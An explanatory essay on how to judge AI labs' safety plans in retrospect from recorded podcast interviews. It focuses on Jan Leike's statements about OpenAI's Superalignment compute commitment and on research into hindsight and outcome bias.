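# Judging AI Lab Safety Plans Retrospectively from Recorded Interviews

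## Recorded safety plans and why people return to them

Since about 2017, senior staff at AI companies have explained in long recorded interviews how they plan to keep increasingly capable systems from doing serious harm. The recordings and transcripts are still online, and some of the plans are now old enough to compare with what the companies later did. A recorded plan is a statement in one of these interviews about what the speaker or the company will do to make AI safe. Judging a plan retrospectively means returning to the recording after events have tested the plan and asking how much credit or blame the speaker and the company deserve.

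People in the field use "lab" to mean a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) is one of the first of these recorded interviews. Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, described it as a nonprofit with about 55 people. According to the written summary of the conversation, OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind so that nobody would race to deploy systems before showing that they were safe. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic, which now competes with both.

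Many of the plans concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave this as the reason existing methods would not work on systems much smarter than the people checking them. A plan for alignment is therefore largely a plan for research that nobody has done yet, and some of it will turn out wrong even if the speaker was honest.

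### Why so much of the evidence is speech

Labs publish their safety plans, but the announcements can be short. Google DeepMind set out its approach in a paper, which Filan (2025) discussed with one of its authors in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. OpenAI introduced its Superalignment project on a single web page and said that it would share more of its roadmap later. About two weeks after that, Rob Wiblin interviewed Jan Leike, who co-led the project, and told listeners that as far as he knew, the episode held as much information about it as anyone could find in public. Wiblin had some reason to promote his own episode, but Leike did clarify on air whether the announcement's figure for computing power included machines on order, which the announcement had not said.

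This also happens outside the labs. After appearing on the programme, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that he had covered a lot that he didn't think the group had written up before.

An interviewer can also keep asking about something a company would leave out of a document. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across the board) arrived within a year or so. Schulman answered that the company might slow down training and deployment. Patel then asked what being careful would involve, what the other labs would do in the meantime, and how long a pause would last. Schulman said he didn't have a good answer to the fifth question, which was what everyone would be waiting for. A lab would be unlikely to publish that answer in a policy, but it is probably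 the most informative one in the exchange.

### The interview programmes

Three programmes account for much of this material. AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast) has run since December 2020. Its host, Daniel Filan, writes in *About* that he talks with researchers about their papers and how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Filan is a specialist himself. METR's *Daniel Filan* lists his doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and his job in risk assessment at METR, which evaluates AI models.

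The 80,000 Hours Podcast comes from a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Wiblin, its first host, studied genetics and economics and worked as an economist for the Australian government, according to 80,000 Hours. He knows the field well but often asks questions on behalf of people who don't. Leike spoke to both Wiblin's programme and AXRP within weeks of the Superalignment announcement, and Wiblin said on air that he would leave the specialist questions to AXRP and concentrate on those of outsiders. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan pressed the specialist's objection that an AI capable enough to do alignment research might be so hard to align that little would be left for it to solve. Both interviews are worth reading for anyone who wants to know what the plan was.

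Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, is a generalist. In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) says he spends about a week preparing for each guest and sometimes codes an algorithm himself to make sure he understands it. Other such programmes include the Future of Life Institute's, on which Lucas Perry talked to Amodei and his sister Daniela about Anthropic for about two hours.

All of these run much longer than an ordinary press interview. Filan's *AXRP* lists one February 2026 episode at two hours and 32 minutes. *Some reasons why Rob thinks long (e.g., 2-6 hour) interviews*, a listener's notes made from memory, explains why they are a good medium. A guest with limited time covers the basic idea and perhaps the main objections. It takes hours to reach the replies to those objections, and the replies to the replies.

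The programmes also publish transcripts. A newspaper reporter usually prints only a few quoted sentences, so the reader cannot see the question that prompted them or the qualification that followed. Other people's notes are even weaker evidence of what someone said. In the same month as Wiblin's 2017 interview with Amodei, the blogger jefftk (2017) posted *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, described in the post as a rough summary of their talk. The summary may well be accurate, but it cannot establish Amodei's exact words.

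The largest difference from the press is how the host treats the guest. In a behind-the-scenes episode from 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and his producer, Keiran Harris, said that guests can look at the questions beforehand. Afterwards they can read the transcript, cut whatever they dislike and re-record passages. Wiblin conceded that this makes for a "very softball interview", but defended it by saying that guests who can cut later don't have to guard every phrase while they talk.

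When guests can withdraw passages before publication, the statements they leave in become stronger evidence of their views. A guest who chose to keep a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as a slip of the tongue. But the published version may lack the passage in which the guest admitted a doubt, and a listener has no way to tell. If a transcript doesn't mention a subject, that is therefore only weak evidence that the guest had nothing to say about it.

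### Five kinds of statement

People in conversation move between predicting, planning, promising and musing without saying so. Five kinds of statement matter when someone later judges what was said. The sentences in the table are invented, and all concern outside testing of a lab's next model.

| Kind | What the speaker is doing | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Saying what they expect to happen, which binds nobody | "By the time our next model is ready, outside testers will probably be checking every large model before release." |
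| Intention | Saying what they or the lab mean to do, open to change for good reason | "We're planning to have outside testers check our next model before we release it." |
| Conditional plan | Saying that a certain action will follow if a certain condition is met | "If our own tests show that the next model could help someone make a biological weapon, outside testers will check it before release." |
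| Commitment | Inviting others to rely on an action even if it later becomes costly | "We won't release the next model until outside testers have checked it, however long that takes, and you can hold us to that." |
| Personal opinion | Giving their own view of what is true or right, without speaking for the lab | "For what it's worth, I think every lab should let outside testers check its models." |

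Suppose the lab then releases the model before any outside tester has seen it. Only the commitment is broken outright. The forecaster was wrong, or at least overconfident, but broke no promise. The person who gave an opinion may be as disappointed by the release as anyone. A lab that announced an intention owes people a reason for the change, and a good enough reason is all it owes. Whether the lab followed the conditional plan depends on what its own tests found, which outsiders may never learn.

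The kinds can overlap. A lab can make a conditional commitment, such as "if our safeguards fall behind, we will stop, and you can rely on that". The lab then has to act only if the condition is met, but backing out at that point would be a breach because it told others they could rely on it. Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish the kinds either, since "we will" can introduce a prediction or a promise. Leike's first answer on AXRP mixed a goal, a commitment of computing power and a research plan. Schulman's talk of slowing down was a tentative conditional plan, because he said only that OpenAI "might want to".

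Personal opinion is the easiest kind of statement to mistake for policy. In the 2017 interview, Wiblin asked whether OpenAI, as a nonprofit, would give the money away if it built a hugely profitable AI. Amodei replied that he personally had no interest in getting rich from AGI. A critic who quoted that reply today as an early OpenAI promise about profits would be treating one employee's attitude as the organisation's policy.

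### Two plans and four questions

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years using 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models. It pairs tests for dangerous abilities with safeguards that the company must have in place before it goes further. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing scaling (training more powerful models) or delaying deployment if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic no longer makes that commitment in the same form.

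Judging either plan fairly requires knowing what the speaker said, whether the plan was reasonable at the time, whether the lab followed it or changed it properly, and whom it bound.

People get details wrong when they talk, so their recorded statements need checking. When Wiblin interviewed Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, about the RSP in May 2024, Wiblin said the policy was first released in October. It was released in September, and nobody on the recording corrected him. A few sentences later, he said DeepMind had yet to publish a similar policy, and Joseph told him it had come out about a week before. A transcript is good evidence of what people said but weaker evidence that they had the facts right, so the text of a written policy takes priority over what people say about it.

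Whether a plan was reasonable depends on what people knew when they made it. OpenAI called its four-year goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed, so missing the goal would not by itself show that the company had been foolish or dishonest. OpenAI also said it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", so the team could properly swap one line of research for another, but it gave no such warning about the computing power.

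Joseph began his account of the RSP by saying that he had to work under the policy but that designing it was not his direct role, and that colleagues knew the details better. His explanation is useful evidence of how a senior manager understood the policy, but it would be odd to hold Anthropic to his wording where the document differs. Speakers also change employers, as Amodei did, and a lab may still be bound by what they announced in its name before leaving.

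The answers can differ. A lab can faithfully follow a plan that was unwise from the start. It can also have a good reason to drop a sensible plan but still wrong the people who relied on it by never telling them.

### Accountability where promises are voluntary

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the forum can be a court, a parliament or a journalist. The obligation can be informal, and so can the consequences, which include bad publicity and a ruined reputation. This definition is more useful for judging recorded plans than the common, looser use of "accountability"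 as praise for organisations that seem open and responsible.

By this standard a podcast interview is not yet accountability. Guests appear by choice and, on Wiblin's programme, can remove any awkward question. They talk mostly about the future, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because publishing information is necessary for accountability but doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Somebody can, however, use the interview transcript later to ask the lab to explain any gap between what its people said and what it did.

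That material matters more where the law requires little. A regulator can penalize a company that breaks a statutory duty, but most of the safety promises that labs make in interviews are voluntary. Leike pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to promise the computing power. Wiblin raised with Joseph the worry that companies might drop their scaling policies, and concluded that such policies would eventually have to become law, with outside bodies or auditors to operate them.

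Where no such law applies, outsiders rely mainly on the lab's own words and can apply mostly informal pressure, such as unfavourable coverage, the opinion of staff and possible recruits, and harder questions in the next interview. Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely giving out information because consequences are possible, even if no one imposes them. A recording helps keep consequences possible because the company cannot later dispute what was said. A host can also ask a returning guest what became of the plans they described last time. Leike, for example, appeared on Wiblin's programme in 2018 as a DeepMind researcher and again in 2023 to talk about Superalignment.

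## Turning an interview into claims that can be checked

Critics can hold a lab to a recorded plan only after they have settled what the speaker claimed. In his two interviews of July 2023, Jan Leike called solving alignment by 2027 a goal, so it would be wrong to read it as a promise by OpenAI. He used the word "commitment" for a share of OpenAI's computing power, and several other accounts left out how he defined that share.

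The procedure below reduces a long interview to a list of short claims. A claim is good enough when two people who disagree about the lab could check it and get the same answer.

1. Fix the source, noting whether the words come from audio, an edited transcript or a clip.
2. Note the recording date and the publication date.
3. Copy the question along with the answer.
4. Separate the answer into single claims.
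5. Label each claim as a forecast, an intention, a conditional plan, a commitment or a personal opinion.
6. Write down its conditions, its deadline and its owner, meaning whoever would have to act.
7. State what would count as fulfilment.

The last three steps leave room for judgement, so it is safer to finish them before looking up what the lab did next.

### The recording and its dates

The audio is the best evidence of what someone said. A transcript is much easier to search and quote, but the person or program that makes it can mishear. In Filan's transcript, square brackets mark small additions, such as an "as possible" that Leike seems to have left off the end of a sentence. Unmarked errors are more of a problem. In the same transcript, Leike talks about a smart model knowing how humans think about "immorality", but he probably said "morality", because he went straight on to talk about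 asking GPT-4 for moral arguments. In Wiblin's transcript, Leike describes testing explanations on a "held-up" piece of text. The usual term is "held-out", for text that researchers keep back for testing.

Neither slip matters much, but an "[inaudible]" in the same transcript could. Leike was describing experiments in which a weak model's answers train a stronger one, and the missing word names the kind of answer he wanted to compare those answers with. A checker can guess the word but should record it as a guess.

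A transcript's average error rate would not help much here, because a harmless error like a dropped "you know" counts at least as much as a dropped "not", which can reverse a claim. Before quoting a sentence against anyone, it is worth listening to the passage again, especially for negatives, numbers and words like "might".

Editing can also change an interview's meaning without any sign in the transcript. Guests on Wiblin's programme can cut and re-record passages, and neither of Leike's transcripts indicates whether OpenAI's staff also reviewed the conversation. If a company did approve a recording, the published words would look more like its own statement. The source entry should therefore include whatever the programme has disclosed about review, along with a dated copy of the transcript in case someone corrects it later.

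The recording date matters because speakers say things like "right now" and "by the end of the year". Filan's transcript doesn't give one, but other evidence narrows it down. OpenAI published its announcement on 5 July 2023. Wiblin told Leike during their conversation that it had come out two weeks earlier, and mentioned that Leike had already done the AXRP interview. Filan must therefore have recorded his interview between about 5 and 19 July. Wiblin says the announcement came "a few weeks ago" in his episode's introduction, but he evidently recorded that later.

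One of Leike's smaller forecasts shows why it matters whether a deadline is counted from an interview's recording or its publication. He told Wiblin that the team would probably have an exciting paper in two or three months on generalisation, which here means how a model trained on easy problems handles hard ones. Counting from the recording, the paper was due between mid-September and mid-October. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reports that the team released a paper in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. That appears to be the paper Leike meant, so it was roughly two months late. The delay would look shorter if counted from the interview's publication. Either way, the miss is minor, and Leike had said only that the paper was probable.

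### The question and the words around it

Much of an answer's meaning depends on the question. Filan asked Leike what would happen if, after four years, AI had become as capable as expected but the team's research had turned out harder than the team had thought. Leike replied that "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal" and added that the team was accountable to that goal.

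This looks like a promise to report any failure if it is quoted without the question. The question narrows it to the case in which the team has worked for the full four years with good enough models and still fallen short. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, a possibility neither man had discussed on the recording. Whether the promise covers the disbanding is a matter of interpretation, and the entry should leave it open.

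Wiblin asked whether there was a plan for delaying deployment if the lab was close to deploying a dangerous system and Leike's team thought it was a bad idea. Leike said that the team would have to be honest about where it stood and publish its evidence, and could then make the case that everyone should "chill out". The labs would have to get together, and they might put more resources into alignment or slow down work on capabilities, but he didn't know what would happen. He later added that OpenAI's nonprofit board had the last say and could refuse to deploy a model. Leike offered honesty and named who would decide, but as an answer to Wiblin's question, this clearly wasn't a plan for delay, and he had none to describe. A critic who left out the question and quoted only the words about slowing down could make it look as if he did.

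Hosts also attribute views to guests who haven't stated them, usually by accident. Filan credited Leike with the view that language models are not very goal-oriented, but wasn't sure whether Leike had said so or whether it was only in "the post". Leike answered that it was in the post and that he didn't think he had said it. Filan then asked whether he believed it, and he said he did. This follow-up question handled the problem well because it got Leike to confirm the claim himself. When Wiblin summed up the four-year target as "kind of a best-case scenario", Leike replied only that a lot of things can be done in four years. He neither accepted nor rejected the description, so nobody should quote him as admitting that the target was a best case.

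A host's paraphrase should count as the guest's claim only if the guest plainly adopts it. For example, Leike answered "That's right" when Filan asked whether the four-year goal meant more than building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would do alignment research at roughly human level. This system was a means to the goal, which was to know how to align something much smarter than people. OpenAI could therefore have built the automated researcher on time and still missed the goal.

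Tone also disappears in print. Leike described a lab under pressure to release a system that might earn it "a billion dollars per week". When Filan asked whether he should take that as OpenAI's official projection, Leike laughed. A reader who saw only the figure could mistake it for a revenue forecast.

Clips carry the greatest risk of being misread, even when the editor doesn't mean to mislead. Wiblin's episode opens, as podcasts often do, with an extract, in which Leike says of the work on alignment that "it's pretty likely going to work, actually". In the full conversation, the remark is part of his answer to a question about why he was more optimistic than many equally well-informed people. Shortly before it, he had said that the future with AI could go really well or really badly and that this was still very much up in the air. Someone who hears only the opening can't tell whether "it"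 means the four-year goal, the general approach or the whole future of AI.

Publishing the full passage afterwards may not undo the damage done by a misleading clip. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after it had been discredited, even when the correction came immediately. However, *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results on whether retracted misinformation continues to affect people's impressions of a person. Both studies concern false claims, so they apply only by analogy to misleading clips, which contain words the speaker really said. They are still a reason to check the context before publishing a quotation rather than rely on a correction.

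### Single claims and their labels

Leike's first substantial answer on AXRP contains at least five claims: the team wanted to solve the problem by mid-2027, Ilya Sutskever would co-lead it, OpenAI was committing computing power, the team was hiring a lot of people, and it would use an automated researcher. Each claim could prove false even if the others were true. OpenAI could have supplied all the promised computing power and still missed the goal, or reached the goal without an automated researcher.

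Separating claims also prevents false contradictions. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market where the plan's chance of success stood at 15%. Leike's own figure was 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Leike pointed out that the market's figure was for success within four years. His was for some version of the current plan eventually aligning superintelligence, with no deadline. He took care not to give a forecast for mid-2027, so a critic who judged the 85% by that date would be testing a claim he didn't make.

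The next step is to label the claims. A useful sign that a claim is a commitment is that the speaker invited others to rely on it. Leike told Filan that the team was betting on turning computing power into progress on alignment, and that OpenAI's 20% commitment meant the team would have that power. He told Wiblin that the commitment showed OpenAI was serious. The team was building its strategy on the promise, and Leike was presenting it to the public as a reason to trust the company, so it is hard to label it as anything other than a commitment.

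The research agenda, by contrast, was an intention, because Leike told Wiblin that the approach would change over the four years and that the team might give up on some areas.

Sometimes the spoken and written labels differ. While talking to Wiblin about honesty, Leike said "we're also making this commitment" and added that the team wanted to share its results widely. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it planned to share them. The entry should include both versions and give priority to the written one. Where two labels fit equally well, it is fairer to hold the lab to the weaker one.

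### Conditions, owners and fulfilment

Leike's timetable depended on the pace of AI progress. When Filan asked where the team should be after two years, Leike worked backwards from the four-year goal and said that the automated researcher should be mostly finished after three, "assuming the capabilities are there". If AI progress slowed, the project might take longer, though the problem would also be less urgent. If it sped up, the team might have less than four years and would have to adapt.

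This condition is reasonable for research that depends on other people's inventions, but it could also excuse almost any delay, because Leike didn't say how anyone would know that the capabilities had arrived. The closest he came was saying that the team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it not smart enough to be useful. The condition therefore requires a model clearly better than GPT-4 at such work, but how much better is unclear. A lab that later relies on such a condition should be able to show which tasks its models couldn't do.

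Leike did give a rough idea of what the finished researcher would be like. To get a lot of work out of it, he said, the team would want it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply research output by ten, a hundred or a thousand. If people's time is the bottleneck, handing over 99% of the work allows at most a hundredfold increase and 99.9% a thousandfold, while a tenfold increase needs only 90%. Leike was evidently talking in orders of magnitude, so scoring him on the exact figures would be pedantic. But a checker can use the fact that he had in mind a system that does nearly all the work rather than one that helps people do it.

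It also matters who "we" refers to. When Leike says what "we" want to achieve, he usually means his team. But the team could not allocate itself a fifth of the company's chips, so the computing commitment was OpenAI's. The 85% forecast was Leike's own.

OpenAI said in part what would count as achieving its main goal. In a footnote to the announcement, it defined solving the problem as including evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike told Filan much the same, and added that a claim of success would need independent assessment because his team was part of OpenAI and people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. Neither source specifies how much of the community has to agree.

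### The AXRP interview as a table

The table applies the procedure to the main claims in Leike's conversation with Filan, recorded sometime between about 5 and 19 July 2023. It uses AXRP's published transcript, with Filan's questions shortened.

| Filan's question | Leike's claim | Kind | Conditions and deadline | Owner | What would count as fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the new team do? | It wants to solve the alignment of superintelligence "within the next four years. So, by mid-2027" | Intention | Timetable depends on the pace of AI progress; mid-2027 | The Superalignment team, for OpenAI | Methods for aligning systems vastly smarter than people, with evidence that convinces outside researchers |
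| Where should you be in two years? | The team should have "a good sense" of which techniques would align the automated researcher | Intention | Same dependence on AI progress; mid-2025 | The team | Techniques that the team would trust, with mostly engineering left to do |
| Where should you be in two years? (same answer) | The team should be "mostly done" with the automated researcher after three years | Intention | Capable enough models must exist; mid-2026 | The team | A system that the team trusts with nearly all its research tasks |
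| Where should you be in two years? (same answer) | If models aren't good enough, the project might take longer; if superintelligence looks likely sooner, the team will adapt | Conditional plan | Unexpectedly slow or fast progress; no date | The team | A changed timetable, with evidence that the pace of AI progress was the reason |
| What will the new team do? | OpenAI is committing "20% of the compute secured so far" | Commitment | No condition; four years, according to the written announcement | OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had or had ordered in July 2023 goes to aligning superintelligence |
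| Will you keep that proportion as you get more? | "It depends how things go", though he is optimistic that the team could get more | Forecast, with no commitment to 20% of later compute | The team needs more and has a good way to spend it; no date | Leike for the forecast; OpenAI would decide | Nothing to fulfil; the forecast fails if OpenAI turns down a well-founded request for more |
| What if the models arrive but the research falls short? | "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal" | Conditional commitment | The goal is missed although capable models exist; mid-2027 by implication | "We": the team, and probably OpenAI | A public statement that the goal was missed |
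| Why are you so optimistic? | 85% that some version of the plan will align superintelligence | Forecast | No deadline | Leike | Superintelligence exists and a version of the plan has aligned it |

Other checkers might label some rows differently. For example, "We have to tell the public" could be a remark about what decency requires rather than a promise. It is labeled a commitment here because Leike then said that the team was accountable to its goal, which invites listeners to hold the team to it. The milestones are weaker than they may look in a table, because Leike introduced them with "probably" and "you would want", in answer to a question he may not have prepared for, and OpenAI didn't publish them in its announcement. They are useful for assessing how the work was going in 2025 or 2026, but missing one would not break a promise.

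### Three versions of the computing promise

Most of the claims in the table could be paraphrased loosely without changing their meaning, but the size of the computing commitment depends on a few words that are easy to drop. Wiblin dropped them in his introduction, when he told listeners that OpenAI would be "giving over 20% of their computational resources" to the project.

| Version | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
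|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's introduction | OpenAI's computational resources, with no date | The Superalignment project, which Leike would oversee | Not stated |
| Leike in the interviews | Everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had on order | The problem of aligning superintelligence, not necessarily his own team | Not stated with the figure |
| OpenAI's announcement | The compute OpenAI had "secured to date", without a definition | Solving the problem, with contributions from many teams | The next four years |

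Even Wiblin's "over" could mean either that OpenAI was handing over 20% or that it was giving more than 20%. His emphasis might make the meaning clear, which is another reason to go back to the audio.

The missing date makes the largest difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, including machines on order, and 1,000 units four years later. Under the announcement, the project is entitled to 20 units at either date. A listener who took Wiblin's introduction to mean a continuing 20% share would expect 200 units after four years. OpenAI could keep its promise in full and still appear to that listener to have delivered only a tenth of what they expected.

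Wiblin did read out the exact wording a few minutes later. He also put a sceptical listener's point to Leike, that 20% of the compute secured so far might end up small next to what OpenAI would have in future. Leike didn't dispute this, but said the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which the new commitment exceeded by much more than three times. The episode therefore gave listeners the means to correct the introduction, but only if they kept listening.

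Leike's definition deserves considerable weight because he was one of the announcement's two authors and defined the phrase the same way in both interviews. But he also spoke loosely at times. Shortly before giving Filan the definition, he said that 20% of OpenAI's compute was not a small number. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a similar tweet from him, "20% of compute is not a small amount". Someone who found only the tweet could in good faith quote Leike in support of a promise he never made, so when a speaker uses both a shorthand and a definition, the definition should govern.

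News coverage of the announcement varied in the same way. The Decoder kept the date by referring to 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post referred to the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which omits "to date" and can suggest that future purchases count. Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of its compute resources to the team. Tech Brew later wrote of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power going to the team.

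Naming the team as the recipient also changes the promise. Leike had told Wiblin that another team might take over a method, scale it up and use much of the computing power, so a complete check would have to count the computing power used for superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company. Figures for the team alone are good evidence, since OpenAI called the team its chief research bet, but they may not cover all of it.

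A loose paraphrase can also understate the promise. At one point Kahn describes it as 20% of OpenAI's "then-available" computing resources. Leike's definition also included machines on order, so OpenAI could have met Kahn's version and still fallen short of the actual promise.

None of these sources settles how fast OpenAI had to deliver. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. If the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the first reading gives the project 20 units a year and 80 in all, while the second gives it 5 a year and 20 in all. If the third also totals 20, the project gets only 3 to 6 units over the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the last.

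An entry for this claim should list all three readings. Leike's definition specifies what the 20% was a share of, but a critic who says OpenAI was behind by a particular date also has to say which schedule they are assuming. Under the third reading, a very small allocation in the first year would not by itself have put the company behind.

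## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of a past plan

Anyone who checks Leike's claims today already knows that OpenAI disbanded his team ten months after announcing it. That knowledge can distort their judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was, and outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result rather than by what the decider could have known.

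A critic with hindsight bias might say that anyone could have seen in July 2023 that the team wouldn't get its computing power. A critic with outcome bias might accept that the odds looked good at the time and still call the plan foolish because it failed. Evidence of what people expected in 2023 could correct the hindsight bias but not the outcome bias, because the second critic already has the odds right.

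### How likely the outcome seemed

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added final sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as true, so three of these groups read a false ending.

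Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people who had read the outcome rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hardly anyone called the outcome certain, so a critic can have this bias and still feel open-minded.

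Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high, which was not significantly better. Another group guessed how students who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last task is closest to what a critic does when asking what OpenAI should have expected in 2023.

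People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall or reconstruct their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, 67% of them mostly remembered higher estimates than they had given after about two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. These are percentages of students and don't measure the size of their errors. The effect was much weaker for events the students thought hadn't happened, where only 57% erred in the expected direction, toward lower estimates.

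Some students had made no forecasts and estimated afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers were skewed in the same direction, and by a similar amount, as those of students who had made forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth therefore found little evidence that stating a forecast protects people from misjudging it later. A recorded forecast helps only if the forecaster looks it up.

### How good the decision was

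In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds of a decision turning out well or badly, to isolate outcome bias. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), averaging 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70.

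The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes.

In medical cases, people may suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, whose result nobody could have predicted. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

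Outside the laboratory the two biases usually act together. In a negligence trial, for example, jurors already know about the damage when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around a city deciding whether to employ a drawbridge operator through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

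Seventy-six Stanford students each listened to about half an hour of testimony. Some heard it as a planning hearing before any flood, and only 24% chose to hire an operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not hiring one.

The students who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability, which points to hindsight bias. But Kamin and Rachlinski accepted that some may have decided who was to blame first, then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. They also acknowledged that a hearing and a trial may be different tasks, since a trial directs attention to blame. An inquiry into a failed safety plan does too, so the experiment is perhaps more relevant here than a pure test of hindsight bias would be.

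### How strong the evidence is

These experiments used small groups of students, and later work gives better estimates of the effects' size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

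*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older analysis of 122 studies, called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That converts to about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups compared are of equal size, so the two results are closer than they look.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 both failed. FORRT lists no sample sizes for the two failures, so it is hard to tell whether they count against the effect or were too small to detect it. The evidence as a whole still favours a real bias of modest average size, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular critic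 is biased or discounting their criticism by a fixed amount.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of Baron and Hershey's outcome bias experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20. They registered their methods in advance and had each person judge only one version of a case instead of both. The result of a decision still affected how people rated it.

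### What a recording can correct

A recording guards against the memory errors that Fischhoff and Beyth found. Leike could honestly but mistakenly remember always doubting that OpenAI would supply the computing power, or a listener could remember him guaranteeing success, and anyone could check either memory against the transcript.

Giving everyone the same transcript doesn't stop them from reading it in light of the outcome. Besides estimating probabilities, Fischhoff's students rated on a seven-point scale how relevant each fact in the passage was. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Although all the students read the same words, those who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

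Leike's reply that keeping the 20% share in future "depends how things go" is also easy to misjudge in hindsight. Someone who has read that the team never received its share may take the reply as an early hint that the promise was weak. If the computing power had arrived on time, the reply would probably have seemed like ordinary caution about purchases OpenAI hadn't made yet. Either way, the reply was about later computing power, so it is poor evidence about the original promise.

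A full transcript may make this distortion worse. A two-hour conversation contains dozens of hesitations and qualifications, and a reader who knows the outcome can nearly always find some that seem to foreshadow it.

### What reduces the bias

In their review of earlier studies, Kamin and Rachlinski report that urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and warning them about hindsight bias all failed to reduce it. Making people consider other possible outcomes helped somewhat, but no known technique removed the bias completely.

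An attempt to reduce hindsight bias in the flood trial failed. In one version, the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these students, 56.0% found the city negligent, compared with 57.7% of those who did not hear this instruction. With about 25 people in each group, that difference is indistinguishable from zero.

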